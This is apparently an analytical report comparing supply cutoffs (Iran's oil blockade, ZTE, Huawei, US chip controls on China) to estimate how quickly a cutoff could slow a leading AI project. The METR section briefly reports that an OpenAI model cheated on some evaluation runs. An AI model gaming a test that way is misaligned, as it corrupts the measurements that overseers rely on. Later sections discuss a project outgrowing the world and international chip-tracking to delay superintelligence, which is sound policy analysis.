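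Consumer prices were rising at an annual rate of 85.8% by late November. Al-Monitor's *Iran’s rial hits record low as inflation tops 85%* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent credited American pressure for the rial's slide. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Rial Falls to Near 3 Million to US Dollar* (2026) attributes the surge in prices to the war. Both are probably partly right, though Bessent has an interest in claiming success. Inflation had already averaged about 18% a year for decades.

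The blockade affects prices by reducing imports as well as oil income. About 75% of Iran's trade went by sea before the war, and the navy stops ships in both directions. Because a loss of imports tends to strengthen a currency, the rial's fall may understate the shortage of goods. Subsidies also delay part of the effect. Laudati and Pesaran found that in earlier crises the government slowed inflation by importing food and medicine at the official exchange rate. That rate was still about 1.96 million rials to the dollar in late November, and the protection shrinks as it approaches the market rate.

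There is no reliable estimate yet of the blockade's effect on Iranian output outside the oil industry. If the three-to-six-month delay from earlier sanctions applied here, the losses would begin between October and January. Tehran has had planned power cuts again, but in wartime these could have many causes besides the blockade.

### What warships changed

| | 2012 | 2018–2019 | Blockade from 14 July 2026 |
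|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 31 December 2011 (US); 23 January 2012 (EU) | 8 May 2018 | 14 July 2026 |
| Legal force | 28 June 2012 (US); 1 July 2012 (EU) | 5 November 2018; 2 May 2019 for buyers with waivers | Same day |
| Exports before, barrels a day | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 1.8 million |
| Exports at the low point | About 1 million | Under 0.5 million | Almost none |
| Time to reach the low point | About 7 months | About a year | Days for shipments; about 3 months for sales |
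| Rial | Lost over half by October 2012 | Lost over half in under 5 months | Lost a third from late August to late November |
| Output | Up to 17% lower (2011–2014) | GDP shrank in 2018 and 2019 | No estimate yet |
| Recovery of exports | In 2016, after sanctions ended | Over several years, through China, with sanctions in force | None by early December |

The blockade cut Iran's oil shipments dozens of times faster than the 2018 sanctions did, but it cut sales, which bring in the money, about four times faster. Warships removed the legal and delivery delays, but Iran could still sell oil it had shipped before they arrived, which accounted for most of the remaining wait. To get a faster result, the blockading country would also have had to seize the tankers holding that oil off Malaysia or persuade China not to buy it.

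The larger difference between the sanctions and the blockade is in leakage. Sanctions left each buyer to decide whether Iranian oil was worth the risk, and over time more of them decided it was. The navy can stop a shipment even when the buyer in China is willing to take that risk. It is unknown whether a blockade would also erode over several years, because this one has lasted less than five months without a break. The smaller cargoes leaving by truck and coastal tanker may be the start of a similar recovery, though they would have to grow about 25-fold to replace the lost crude.

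Blockading a country also takes more resources than writing a regulation, and the target can fight back. Attacks on ships in and around the Strait of Hormuz rose from 15 in August to 18 in September and 25 in the first two weeks of October. Japan likewise attacked in 1941 while it still had stocks left. The United States had already suspended the blockade once for negotiations, and in early December it was still holding indirect talks with Iran. Iran says it would reopen the strait within two days if the United States ended the blockade, eased sanctions and released some frozen assets.

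If that happened, exports could return much faster than they did after 2012 or 2018. Tens of millions of barrels are already on ships inside the Gulf, and 20 empty tankers with room for about 38 million more are waiting off Sri Lanka. After those first cargoes, the pace would depend on how many wells Iran has shut and how badly the strikes damaged Kharg.

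## Company records: firms and AI developers cut off from chips and parts

A single company can run short much sooner than a country can, and its records often show when it did. A listed company has to tell investors promptly if it stops work, and its accounts list its sales and inventories. The fastest cutoffs of recent years stopped production in about three weeks, while the cutoff aimed at Huawei took well over a year to reduce the company's sales.

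### ZTE, 2018

In March 2017 ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, agreed to plead guilty to sending American technology to Iran. As part of the settlement, BIS suspended a seven-year ban on the company's access to American goods. It activated the ban on 15 April 2018, because ZTE had falsely claimed to have disciplined the employees responsible. On 9 May, 24 days later, ZTE, which had about 75,000 employees, told the Hong Kong stock exchange that its main operating activities had ceased.

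American companies made an estimated 25 to 30% of ZTE's components, including many of the processors it needed to make phones. The order had no wind-down period. It also made much of ZTE's existing stock useless, because this kind of ban forbids a company to deal in any American goods covered by the export rules, including goods that have already left the United States. ZTE could not safely sell a base station built around an American chip, even if it had bought the chip before the order. ZTE obeyed because it had customers worldwide and hoped for a settlement. A company with nothing to gain from obeying could have kept using its parts and lasted longer.

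BIS had restricted ZTE once before, with almost no effect. On 8 March 2016 it put the company on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. Sixteen days later it issued a temporary licence, and it kept renewing this until it took ZTE off the list in 2017. ZTE relied heavily on American chips both times, so the difference in outcome came mostly from the temporary licence.

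The 2018 ban on ZTE lasted 89 days. President Trump announced on 13 May that he was working to get the company back into business. In June ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and replace its board, and BIS lifted the ban on 13 July. ZTE's full-year revenue fell by only 21%.

### Car plants short of magnets and chips, 2025

On 4 April 2025 China began to require export licences for seven rare-earth metals and for magnets containing them. The rule applied at once and to buyers in every country. China makes about 90% of the world's rare-earth magnets, which carmakers need for electric motors, sensors and power steering. Officials could take up to 45 working days to decide each application, and they soon received hundreds. CLEPA, the European association of car-parts makers, said on 4 June that officials had approved only about a quarter of the applications and that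 several production lines in Europe had stopped.

China exported 1,238 tonnes of magnets in May, 74% less than a year earlier, according to Chinese customs figures. Ford closed its Chicago plant for a week that month. Suzuki stopped making most versions of its Swift on 26 May, 52 days after the Chinese rule began. Suzuki cited only a shortage of parts, but press reports traced the shortage to the rule. Exports recovered after the United States and China reached a truce in June, and by August they were higher than a year before.

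The next shortage came faster. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, because it feared the owner would move Nexperia's technology out of Europe. On 4 October China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packages about 70% of the company's chips. Honda stopped its car plant in Celaya, Mexico, on 28 October, 24 days after the ban. China began granting exemptions in early November, but Honda still estimated that the shortage would cut that year's operating profit by ¥150 billion. In December it announced further stoppages in Japan and China because of a chip shortage.

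Nexperia's chips are simple, and many cost a few cents. Other companies make similar ones, but a carmaker has to test and approve a new supplier's part before using it. The European carmakers' association, ACEA, said in October that approving new suppliers and building up new production would take several months, while existing stocks would last a few weeks. Carmakers hold little stock because storage costs money and deliveries are normally reliable. Without an approved second supplier, they couldn't finish a car, however much they were willing to pay.

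The Honda and Suzuki cases show how fast a cutoff can work, but they aren't typical, because most car plants kept running through both shortages. China also relented within weeks each time, so it is unknown how many plants would have closed by the sixth month or how many would have found other parts.

### Huawei, 2019 to 2023

On 16 May 2019 BIS put Huawei, the world's largest maker of network equipment, and 68 of its affiliates on the Entity List. Four days later it issued a 90-day licence that let Huawei maintain existing networks and phones. BIS extended this licence five times, until 13 August 2020.

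The licence didn't cover parts for new products, but Huawei could still get many of those lawfully. Chips made abroad usually needed no American licence if controlled American content made up less than a quarter of their value. Micron, an American memory-chip maker, resumed some sales within about a month, after its lawyers concluded that some of its products fell outside the rule. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made the phone processors Huawei designed, did not have to stop supplying them.

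Huawei used the time to stockpile. Its annual report shows that its inventories grew by 73% in 2019, to 167 billion yuan. In the second quarter of 2020, a year after the listing, it sold more phones than any other company, according to the research firm Canalys.

BIS closed the largest gap on 15 May 2020 by requiring manufacturers anywhere in the world to get a licence to make chips to Huawei's designs with American equipment or software. Manufacturers had 120 days to finish and ship chips already in production, so deliveries could continue until mid-September. TSMC said in July that it had taken no new orders from Huawei since the rule came out. In August BIS extended the rule to chips that other companies had designed, so that Huawei couldn't buy those instead.

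| Year | Huawei's revenue (billion yuan) | Change | Main event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 721 | | |
| 2019 | 859 | +19% | Entity List, May |
| 2020 | 891 | +4% | TSMC's last deliveries, September |
| 2021 | 637 | −29% | First full year without TSMC |
| 2022 | 642 | +1% | |
| 2023 | 704 | +10% | Phone with a Chinese-made chip, August |
| 2024 | 862 | +22% | |

Huawei's nine-month and annual figures imply that its revenue first fell in the last quarter of 2020, by about 11%. That was about 17 months after the listing but only about five months after the rule that cut off TSMC. In June 2019 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, predicted revenue of about $100 billion in both 2019 and 2020. Revenue instead grew in both years and did not fall to that level until 2021, when it was $99.9 billion.

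Huawei's consumer division, which sells phones and other products, accounted for 94% of the fall in 2021. Some of that came from the sale of Honor, its cheaper phone brand, in November 2020, though Huawei sold the brand largely because it could no longer supply Honor with chips. Huawei made its remaining processors last by selling far fewer phones. The research firm Counterpoint found that Huawei had run out of its own processors by the third quarter of 2022, two years after TSMC's last delivery.

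On 29 August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro phone. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart, found that SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, had made the phone's processor with a 7-nanometre process. TSMC had used a more advanced 5-nanometre process for Huawei's 2020 processor, so after three years Huawei had a domestic replacement that was still less advanced than the one it had lost. Huawei's revenue in 2024 was within 4% of its 2020 peak.

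### Chip controls that Nvidia could design around

American controls on selling advanced chips to Chinese AI developers are the closest precedent for cutting off an AI project. They began on 7 October 2022 with a rule covering chips that exceeded limits on both processing speed and the rate of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, reduced the data exchange rate of its A100 chip from 600 gigabytes a second to 400. By November it was offering the modified chip to Chinese customers as the A800. It later did the same with its faster H100, which became the H800.

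BIS published tighter limits on 17 October 2023 and told Nvidia six days later to apply them at once. A companion rule on chip-making equipment took effect on 17 November and, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, extended the licence requirement to 21 countries besides China and Macau. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, says in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute* that the United States lost a year because the first rule was flawed. He adds that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had reportedly bought 20,000 A100s before the controls tightened and may have obtained H800s too.

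DeepSeek trained V3, a model it released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, according to its technical report. More than two years after the first controls, one of China's best developers was working with a chip that Nvidia had made to comply with them. Chips are durable, so a developer can use a stockpile for years.

Advance warning helped Chinese chipmakers as well. On 2 December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need and which Huawei was importing from South Korea. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* points out that the press had reported the plan six months earlier, and that Huawei used those months to stockpile the memory.

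The US government also changed its policy several times. In April 2025 it began to require a licence for the H20, another chip that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market, and Nvidia warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion. In July Nvidia announced that the government would grant licences. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, officials had presumed they would refuse applications to sell China the much faster H200, but a rule effective from 15 January 2026 made them consider these case by case. Applications had to meet conditions such as sufficient supply in the United States.

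Another gap opened in May 2025, when the US government announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which the previous administration had written to limit chip sales worldwide. Quartz (2026) describes concern that Chinese companies then obtained Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance that, under a 2023 requirement, sales to companies headquartered in China still needed a licence wherever the buyer was. If companies had misread the law, BIS took a year to correct them. The guidance also let legitimate data centres keep using the chips they had.

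### Smuggling

Estimates of chip smuggling rely on indirect evidence because nobody reports it. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips that together draw more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If each chip, with its share of servers and cooling, needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, that is about 750,000 to a million chips.

Part of their evidence comes from trade statistics. Taiwan's export records, like those used to track trade with Russia, give only the destination, but China records where imported goods were made. China reports importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China, because many servers arrive through countries such as Malaysia. Some of these are ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. But those passing through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000, which suggests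 they are AI servers.

Nanos and colleagues value this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, that would buy some 220,000 chips, well short of the number implied by 1.5 gigawatts. The two figures needn't conflict, since the trade data cover one year and only some routes. Nanos and colleagues believe the largest source is chips re-exported from the United States. That part of the estimate relies on data they sell to subscribers, so outsiders can't easily check it.

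Enforcement was slow even when officials had a suspect. BIS was investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company, for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* cites reports that the Commerce Department paused the investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted BIS, and held up a listing for months. The department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, after the affair became public.

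### Rented computing and the rule of November 2026

A Chinese developer can rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet instead of smuggling one in. The Russian technology site ServerNews (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, put China's access to foreign cloud computing at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and projected 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The estimate dates from October, before the United States restricted this trade.

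The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026, just over four years after the first chip controls. BIS announced it, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires licences for most sales of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

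"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is around 760 H100s. DeepSeek's cluster for V3 was nearly three times that size. Several data centres count as one if the operator links them to share work, so a customer can't stay under the limit by renting 700 H100s in each of ten linked buildings.

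The rule doesn't end existing rentals immediately. A data centre that was already above the limit has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or it may "face future export restrictions". That threat works only on operators that want more American chips later. Nanos and colleagues note that, under the rule, a Chinese company may still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

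New supplies may have stopped long before that deadline. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they couldn't deliver servers already on order. Banks have reportedly suspended loans for data centres with Chinese tenants. Companies over-complied in the same way after the sanctions on Russia's oil companies. If the reports are right, deliveries of new machines stopped within days, while Chinese customers could still use the machines already running.

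The effect on AI models will take longer. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, from unnamed sources, that Moonshot AI, maker of the Kimi models, usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that to grow to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, and the new rule could push the release into 2027.

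Moonshot's expectation is a forecast, and the company may have reasons to exaggerate or play down the damage. If the forecast is right, and each release brings about the same progress as before, Moonshot would make six months' worth of progress in a year and fall another six months behind. Outsiders would see the delay only when the next release failed to appear, which could be up to six months after the cutoff.

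### China's own chips

Chinese factories can't buy extreme ultraviolet machines, the most advanced machines for printing chips. SMIC makes 7-nanometre chips with older machines by repeating some steps, which raises the cost and the number of faulty chips. *Silent Saboteurs* cites a report that the share of usable AI chips on one of its lines rose from 20% to 40% in about a year. American engineers had to leave China's advanced factories in 2022, but Dutch and Japanese toolmakers could keep servicing the machines they had sold because their governments had not banned it. A tighter ban would have made the machines wear out faster.

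In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each is slower. They think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030.

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), also from Epoch AI, uses satellite images to estimate the computing capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres. Cottier and Bye estimated the site's power from the number and size of its rooftop cooling units, then worked out how many of Huawei's Ascend chips that power could run. They put the capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

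By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold about 907,000 Ascend 910C chips, each with about three-quarters of the computing power of an H100. Together they equal about 690,000 H100s, and Huawei had also sold 600,000 older, weaker Ascend chips. The foreign computing power that Chinese companies could rent in 2026 at least roughly matched that of all the Ascend chips sold by that spring, which helps explain why Moonshot fears losing it.

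### How far behind is China?

*America and China*, an essay by Dan Wang published by Freedom Frequency, puts the United States' total computing power at about seven times China's. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the ratio at nine to one. Both ratios are far below the 25-fold gap between Huawei and Nvidia. The comparisons aren't equivalent, since Nvidia sells worldwide and Huawei isn't China's only chipmaker, but much of the difference probably comes from American chips that Chinese companies have bought, smuggled or rented.

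*Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that the gap would widen from 6-fold to 12-fold in 2027 with strict enforcement against smuggling and remote access and an end to H200 licences. By 2030 it would be 17-fold if China's chip production grows slowly, or 5-fold if it grows fast. If the United States instead let Chinese firms rent from American cloud companies, the gap would shrink to between 3-fold and 5-fold by 2030.

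The gap in models is much smaller, and its size depends on the comparison. The strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download, are mostly Chinese. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days since a closed model first matched a given open-weight model's score. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks that models can complete, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses tests of hacking skill. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, looks at what the new restrictions might do.

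| Comparison | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Open-weight models, length of tasks | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Z.AI's GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Chinese laboratories in general | 6–9 months | Freedom Frequency |
| Chinese models under the new restrictions | Up to 9 months | Ahmed |

A gap in computing power can be turned into a rough delay. According to Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability about every eight months. Suppose each side's computing power also doubles every six months. Useful computing power then doubles 12/8 + 12/6 = 3.5 times a year, and a country with a seventh of its rival's computing power lags by

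log₂ 7 ÷ 3.5 = 0.8 years, or about ten months.

The measured lags are all shorter than that, probably in part because Chinese developers learn from American models. Under the same assumptions, widening the gap in computing power from 6-fold to 12-fold would add only three and a half months. A constant ratio produces a constant delay, so the follower falls further behind only if the ratio keeps growing. The calculation treats a country's computing power as a single pool, although a Chinese developer could concentrate its chips on one model while American companies use theirs to serve customers. The delay would be shorter if methods improved faster than Egan's figure implies.

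### Late or failed?

The gap between American and Chinese models has not clearly widened in four years, which supports the view that the controls have failed. According to Egan, DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, a little over four months after OpenAI released o1, which performed about as well. Raschka puts the gap at about three months in December 2026. The methods behind these figures differ too much to prove that the gap has narrowed, but neither figure suggests that it has grown. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that earn Anthropic, a leading American developer, most of its money. Opponents, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also argue that the controls push China to build its own chips sooner.

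Heim argues that the controls take effect late because they work by limiting how many chips a country can accumulate. In his view, a developer can still find 20,000 chips somewhere and train a good model at first. The limit begins to hurt when a leading model needs far more chips or when millions of people want to use it. With fewer chips, a developer also runs fewer experiments and serves fewer paying customers, which leaves it less money for its next generation of models. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his company's problem was the bans on advanced chips, not money.

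Some evidence from 2024 counts against a chip shortage in China. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, said in the same ChinaTalk interview that renting AI chips reportedly cost less in China than in the United States. This could mean that China had enough chips, or that its companies had not yet found much use for them.

"Late" describes the hardware controls better, given the gap in computing power and Moonshot's fears. But it can become an irrefutable excuse, because supporters can always say that the damage is still to come. It also obscures the difference between two delays. Some of the four years passed because chips last and developers had stocks. Much of the rest passed because the United States let Nvidia redesign its chips, tolerated rentals abroad and reopened sales that it had closed. If the United States had shut all those routes in October 2022, it would have faced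 only the first delay, and nobody knows how long that would have lasted.

The year 2027 should provide a better test, because smuggling and remote access are both becoming harder. If the gap in computing power doubles and the lag in models stays at three or four months, it will be hard to argue that the controls constrain AI development at all.

A longer lag would be harder to attribute to a lack of chips, because OpenAI and Anthropic have also been getting better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. One of The Business Times' sources blames these safeguards for part of the delay to GLM-5.5. Developers can also fall behind for reasons other than chips. Amazon's Ergo, an open-weight model from a company with full access to American chips, was 177 days behind the leading closed models in Raschka's comparison, almost twice as far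 behind as Kimi.

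## Applying the record to an AI project

China's AI developers were already behind when the United States restricted their chips. It is harder to say whether a cutoff could restrain a project that is ahead, because that project might use its lead to become dominant before it runs short of supplies.

### Could a leader outgrow its suppliers?

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that the country leading in AI might come to produce nearly all of the world's output. Countries now grow at roughly steady rates, so one that is eight times larger than another stays about eight times larger if their rates are equal. Once AI can do both mental and physical work, a country could turn its output into more labour, and its growth would speed up as it got bigger. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

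Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k·Y₀·t)

where Y₀ is an economy's starting size, t is time and k is a constant. Suppose two economies start at 60 and 40. By the time the larger has grown to 600, the smaller has reached only 100, so the ratio between them has widened from 1.5 to 6.

The leader needs more than half of world output for this to work, because otherwise the other countries could trade with each other and outgrow it. Davidson accepts that no country makes everything it needs, with semiconductors as his main example. He imagines that a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut every country's output to a third, which would still leave such a leader ahead. He thinks the leader would more plausibly withdraw from trade gradually, so that its growth slowed but its output never fell.

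In both versions the leader chooses when trade ends. Hostile suppliers would choose a time that was worse for the leader. They could also withhold only the goods it finds hardest to replace while continuing to trade with each other, so the damage would be shared much less evenly. The fall to a third is an illustration, not an estimate.

Davidson thinks it is unlikely but plausible that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. In his example, a company starts with $1 trillion of machines and factories that can copy themselves once a month. After nine months it has $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. In that case, a cutoff that took a year to work would come too late. But Davidson originally expected physical capital to double only about once a year at that stage, which would leave the company still tiny compared with the rest of the world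 after nine months. He has since come to see faster growth as more plausible.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, went further in the discussion of Davidson's essay. He thought China, or perhaps even Israel, could outgrow the rest of the world if it had a six-month lead during very rapid AI progress, provided there was no war or trade embargo. The whole argument depends on that condition, because a small country would have to import almost everything.

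Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has since published *AI 2040*, a plan that relies on control of the chip supply. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the two governments would jointly decide who gets new chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides can inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. The technology to monitor activity in the data centres would take one to two years to prepare.

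Both countries agree to Plan A, so it isn't an embargo. It avoids the problem of a resisting target, but it still has to deal with cheating. An embargo on an unwilling project is closer to the historical cases.

### Choosing the reference class

Estimates of how quickly a cutoff would stop an AI project depend heavily on the reference class, the set of past cases used to make the estimate. If the project is like Honda's plant in Mexico, a cutoff will stop it in 24 days, but if it is like China's AI developers, it may still be advancing four years later.

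| Past case | Input and type | Alternative sellers | Stocks | Enforcement | Time until an effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1941 | Oil, consumable | Few | One to two years | Law | War came first, after 135 days |
| United States, 1973 | Oil, consumable | Many | Commercial stocks | Law, through oil companies | About 10 weeks, for imports |
| Honda, 2025 | Simple chips, consumable | Several, but not yet approved | A few weeks | Law | 24 days |
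| Huawei, 2020 | Phone processors, consumable | Almost none | Large | Law | About 5 months |
| Russian airlines, 2022 | Spare parts for durable aircraft | Few | Parts from other aircraft | Law | Signs of trouble after 22 months |
| Chinese AI developers, 2022 | AI chips, durable | Few, with many gaps in the rules | Existing chips | Law | No clearly wider gap after 4 years |
| Russia's reserves, 2022 | Access to money | None for the frozen part | None for the frozen part | Law, through financial companies | 2 days |
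| Iran, 2026 | Oil exports | Does not apply | Oil already in Asia | Force | About 3 months, for sales |

An AI project keeps its chips and can train one model after another on them. Huawei's phone business is a misleading comparison because it needed a new processor for every phone it made. The cutoffs that stopped production within weeks all involved parts that the target used up or, in ZTE's case, could no longer legally use.

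A cutoff of new AI chips therefore belongs in the same category as the Chinese developers' case, because the chips are durable goods from very few makers. But the four-year delay in China reflects all the routes that the United States left open, so it overestimates the delay for a cutoff without those gaps. The durable-input formula can estimate the delay for that stricter cutoff.

Cutting off spare parts for servers and cooling equipment would take effect slowly, as it has with Russian airlines, because a data centre can run for a long time on repairs and on parts from broken machines. A provider could cut off rented computing at once, much as foreign governments froze Russia's reserves.

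None of these cases quite matches Davidson's leader, which produces more than half of the world's output. Nearly all the targets were much smaller than the countries restricting them. The main exception is the Arab embargo on the United States. The Arab countries had a strong position in one vital good, oil, as the chip-making countries now do in chips, but the United States could buy oil elsewhere.

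### How fast AI is advancing

METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can do. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time, with length measured by how many hours a human expert would need. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity.

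According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), this horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but about every 131 days for models released since 2023. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's later estimate of the post-2023 doubling time as 129 days, with a range of 104 to 158. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

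The current pace may be faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. AP (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its AI about twice as fast as a year ago, according to METR. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) adds that METR would not be surprised by any speed-up between 1.3-fold and 3-fold. If a twofold speed-up in development also doubled the growth rate of the time horizon, the horizon's doubling time would fall to about 65 days.

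These figures are hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's public tests have also become less useful, since its tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Its result for one OpenAI model ranged from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated.

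Doublings also differ in how much progress they represent. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, and OpenAI's figure was growing more slowly than the trend predicts.

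The number of times the time horizon doubles is therefore a rough measure of how far a project gets before a cutoff takes effect, but it doesn't measure the project's income, factories or share of world output.

### A worked example

These estimates assume that a project owns all its chips and that 10% of them wear out each year. They also assume that, without a cutoff, its fleet would double every six months in the low estimate and every year in the high one. The cutoff counts as binding once the fleet is half the size it would otherwise have reached.

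With a six-month doubling time, the growth rate g is 0.693 ÷ 0.5 = 1.386 a year, and the durable-input formula gives

0.693 ÷ (1.386 + 0.1) = 0.466 years, or 170 days.

With a one-year doubling time, it gives 319 days. The other delays come from past cases.

| Interval | Low estimate | Basis | High estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement time | 4 days | UN embargo on Iraq, 1990 | 99 days | EU oil ban, 2022 |
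| Legal delay | 0 days | US ban on ZTE, 2018 | 120 days | US rule cutting Huawei off from TSMC, 2020 |
| Delivery delay | 0 days | Freeze of Russia's reserves, 2022 | 70 days | US oil imports, 1973 |
| Fall to half the planned fleet | 170 days | Fleet would double every six months | 319 days | Fleet would double every year |
| **Total from the prompting event** | **174 days** | | **608 days** | |

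Dividing by METR's doubling time of 129 days gives

174 ÷ 129 = 1.3 doublings

and

608 ÷ 129 = 4.7 doublings.

Before the cutoff took effect, the project's time horizon would grow about 2.5-fold in the low estimate and 26-fold in the high one. If its abilities doubled every 65 days, they would double 2.7 to 9.4 times in that period.

These counts are probably too high. They assume that the project advances at full speed until its fleet is half the planned size, but its progress should begin to slow soon after deliveries stop. Egan estimates that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every eight months, which adds 1.5 doublings of useful computing power a year. A fleet that doubles every six months adds two more. Without new chips, the total falls from 3.5 doublings a year to about 1.4, or 40% of the earlier pace. This rough correction lowers the low estimate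 from 1.3 doublings to about 0.5 and the high estimate from 4.7 to about 3.6.

In the corrected high estimate, 2.2 of the 3.6 doublings happen before deliveries fall. The coalition could prevent most of those by agreeing sooner and allowing no wind-down period. It could do little about the rest, which come from the chips the project already has.

The next table starts from the uncorrected low estimate and changes one input at a time.

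| Change | Days from the prompting event | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 1.3 |
| Coalition needs 99 days to agree | 269 | 2.1 |
| Coalition needs 400 days to agree, as in the Rhodesian case | 570 | 4.4 |
| Wind-down period of 120 days | 294 | 2.3 |
| Deliveries continue for 70 days | 244 | 1.9 |
| Fleet would have doubled only once a year | 323 | 2.5 |
| A quarter of purchases still get through | 274 | 2.1 |
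| Half of purchases still get through | Never | |
| Project has spare chips equal to half its fleet | 275 | 2.1 |
| Project rents 30% of its chips and loses them at once | 87 | 0.7 |
| A fleet 20% below plan counts as binding | 59 | 0.5 |
| Abilities double every 65 days | 174 | 2.7 |
| Abilities double every 196 days | 174 | 0.9 |

Slow agreement and heavy leakage delay the cutoff the most. The wear rate hardly matters, since a ban on spare parts that tripled it to 30% a year would bring the halfway point forward by only 20 days. The ban would matter much more to a sender that wanted to shut the project down, because the fleet would halve in 2.3 years instead of seven.

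Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can replace a leading company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a deliberate slowdown. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. If the prompting event happened on 1 January 2027, the cutoff would bind in late June 2027 on the low estimate and at the end of August 2028 on the high one. By their forecast, a slow cutoff would probably miss the period that matters most.

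The low estimate also falls within Davidson's nine-month window for a company, with about three months left. If the company's machines doubled monthly, its $1 trillion would grow to about $50 trillion in 174 days. Halving its planned chip supply might not stop machines that could by then build more of themselves, unless they also depended on imported parts or materials.

### Could it happen faster?

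An AI project depends on unusually few suppliers. *Introducing Plan A* says new chips are easy to control because only a few companies can design them and only a few factories can make them, all in the United States, China or countries under their strong influence. The Huawei case partly supports this. TSMC obeyed the 2020 rule at once, but the US government had taken a year to write it.

The chip shortage may also make a cutoff cheaper for the suppliers. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports that AI companies want more chips than manufacturers can supply (CNAS 2026). Five big technology companies alone planned to spend almost $700 billion in 2026, most of it on AI. A chip maker that refused one customer could presumably sell the same chips to another. Agreement on a cutoff should therefore be easier than it was for the EU in 2022, when cutting off Russia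 meant losing fuel that the EU needed.

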